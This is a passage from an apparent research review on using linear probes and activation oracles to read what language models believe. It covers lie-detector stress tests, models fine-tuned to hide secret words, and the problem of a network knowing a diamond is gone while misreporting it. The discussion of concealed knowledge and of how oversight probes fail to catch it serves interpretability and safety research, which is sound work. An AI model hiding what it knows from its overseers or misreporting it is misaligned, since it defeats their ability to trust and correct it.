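The main weakness of these oracles for computing a posterior is that nobody trained them to express uncertainty, and they often guess when they have little information. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues reduced the guessing in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) by using better training data and states from five layers instead of one. They also drew ten answers to each question about a secret word and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. Precision rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer.

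They also found that, on a task about detecting flattery of the user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although the margin between its "Yes" and "No" had an AUC of 0.83. The oracle answered "No" too readily, a bias similar to that of Villuri and colleagues' small model, which always answered YES. An oracle's outputs therefore need the same recalibration as the outputs they were meant to replace.

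### Truth, or something that goes with it?

A probe trained to detect truth can instead learn any property that coincides with truth in its training data. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe a case from their earlier work. A published probe did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but its training data contained no negations. When they added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they retrained the probe on other negated statements.

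Better methods seem to have solved that particular problem. *Social Priors* (2026) fits one direction for truth while accounting separately for whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. On Qwen3-32B, the truth direction had an AUC of 1.0 for both kinds of sentence.

Role-play is a harder test, because a character can sincerely hold false beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists. It tested eight existing probes, and many failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when they had to separate right from wrong answers by the same character. Similarly, when a network reads a report by a mistaken inspector, a probe might pick up the inspector's view instead of the network's.

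Some evidence suggests that models represent what is true separately from what a character believes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares falsehoods that people in a character's era believed with falsehoods that they didn't. The direction that separates these is almost unrelated to the direction for truth, so a probe that finds the truth direction could ignore what the character believes. But the paper acknowledges that its truth probe may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is.

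A deeper problem is that people can only label what they can check. Herrmann and Levinstein list properties that would fit the same labels as truth, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by scientists". More training data of the same kind won't distinguish these properties from truth. A linear probe has an advantage over a large reporter because it is too simple to simulate a human judge by itself. But it could still learn to report what people would conclude if the network already represents that. A network trained to predict human writing is likely to represent what people would conclude, since this helps predict what they write.

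Mallen and colleagues' results only partly answer this question. Their probes generalized from easy questions to hard ones, which is encouraging, but their test distinguished the truth from what the model would output, not from what a careful person would believe.

Researchers also can't replace labels about the world with labels about what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because verifying a model's hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. They could train test models only where the hidden belief was visible, in their case in the model's written reasoning. They also surveyed seven families of existing test models and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they had been trained to say.

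### Does the network use what the probe reads?

A probe can find information that doesn't affect the network's behavior. To test for this, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the internal state along each probe's direction and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than the probability of a random ending. The normalized effect was 0.439 for their "true" direction and 0.155 for the direction from the average state for false statements to the average state for true ones. Another method's direction scored 0.411 even though it transferred poorly to new topics, so a direction can affect the answers without reliably indicating truth.

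Whether the network has to use the information depends on the standard of honesty. An accurate and calibrated reading gives a useful posterior about the diamond even if the network ignores the information. But the claim that the network knows the diamond is gone and is misreporting it requires that the information guide what the network does.

Timing also matters for that claim. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers probed a model for its secret choice in a guessing game and found that the choice seemed to drift. The paper suggests that the model may never have settled on a choice, and that the probe only found what the model favored when asked. Similarly, asking a network about tampering could make it consider tampering for the first time. Its internal state after the question can still be used to score a hypothesis, but doesn't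 show that the network had been hiding the answer.

### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the readings are mostly right on questions where the network ought to know the answer. If they are probabilities, a proper scoring rule should judge them.
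- **Coherence:** the readings roughly obey the laws of probability, stay the same when the wording changes, and also work for combined claims such as "A and B".
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading works on every subject.
- **Use:** the network relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

No method so far does well on all four:

| Method | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
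|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues' search | 71%, against 84% with labels | Trained on negation, but fragile when wording changes | Sensitive to the prompt | Little evidence |
| Mallen and colleagues' best probe | AUC of 0.79 on Bob's hardest questions | Little evidence | Transfers from easy to hard questions within a task | Little evidence |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe | Best of the six methods they compared | Poor in a strict test | Transfers across three subjects | Moderate effect on answers |
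| Karvonen and colleagues' oracles | 14–35% of hidden facts about invented people | Bias towards "No" | One oracle for every subject | Little evidence |

The earlier coherence test, on probabilities read by sAwMIL, was the strict one. It allowed almost no rounding error, so "poor" may be too harsh.

These studies' biggest shortcoming for computing a posterior is how they measure accuracy. Most report AUC or the share of right answers, but the base-rate correction depends on the probabilities themselves.

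Even a method that met all four standards could be reading an internal state that tracks what the best available inspection would conclude, instead of one that tracks the truth. The network would constantly use such a state to predict what people write, which meets one of the standards, and the state could also meet the other three.

The standard of use offers the best chance of distinguishing a state that represents the diamond's presence from one that represents the inspectors' conclusion, because it requires a state to function as a belief. Changing the first state should change the network's forecast of what a scale under the diamond would read, even if nobody will ever look at the scale, while changing the second should mainly affect forecasts of the inspectors' reports. This test would need a network that makes both kinds of forecast, and an edit precise enough to change one state without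 the other.

### A second reporter

An activation oracle is a reporter in Christiano and colleagues' sense, and a probe is a very small reporter that answers only one question. Anyone who uses either one still has to ask whether its answers reflect what the network represents.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle trained on a network's internal states can miss information that another oracle detects there. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", then trained an oracle on the internal states of each copy. For the copies that gave hints most freely, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time, and oracles trained on copies with a different secret named it 71% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with the same secret named it only 35% of the time, although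 one would expect them to be especially good at finding it.

Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. Like the original network, these oracles contained information that didn't appear in their output. They probably learned to ignore "leaf" because it was present in nearly every training example and so didn't help them tell those examples apart. The gap was smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about their secret, and every oracle did worse on those models.

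An oracle can also answer correctly without showing what the first network knew. Bauer and colleagues describe text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the original text from the internal states and answers from that text. If it recovered the vault's source code this way, it might correctly conclude that the diamond is gone even though the first network had missed the theft. Its answer would still be useful as a second opinion.

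Reading internal states therefore replaces one indirect measure of what the network knows with another, though usually one that is easier to check. A linear probe is small, nobody trains it to win approval, and researchers can test it on models in which they planted secrets. As Mallen and colleagues point out, a probe can also add information even when it is no more accurate than the output, because the two may make different mistakes. But when the question is about a vault that nobody can open, relying on the probe still means assuming, without a test, that the direction it learned from questions people could check has the same meaning for one they can't.
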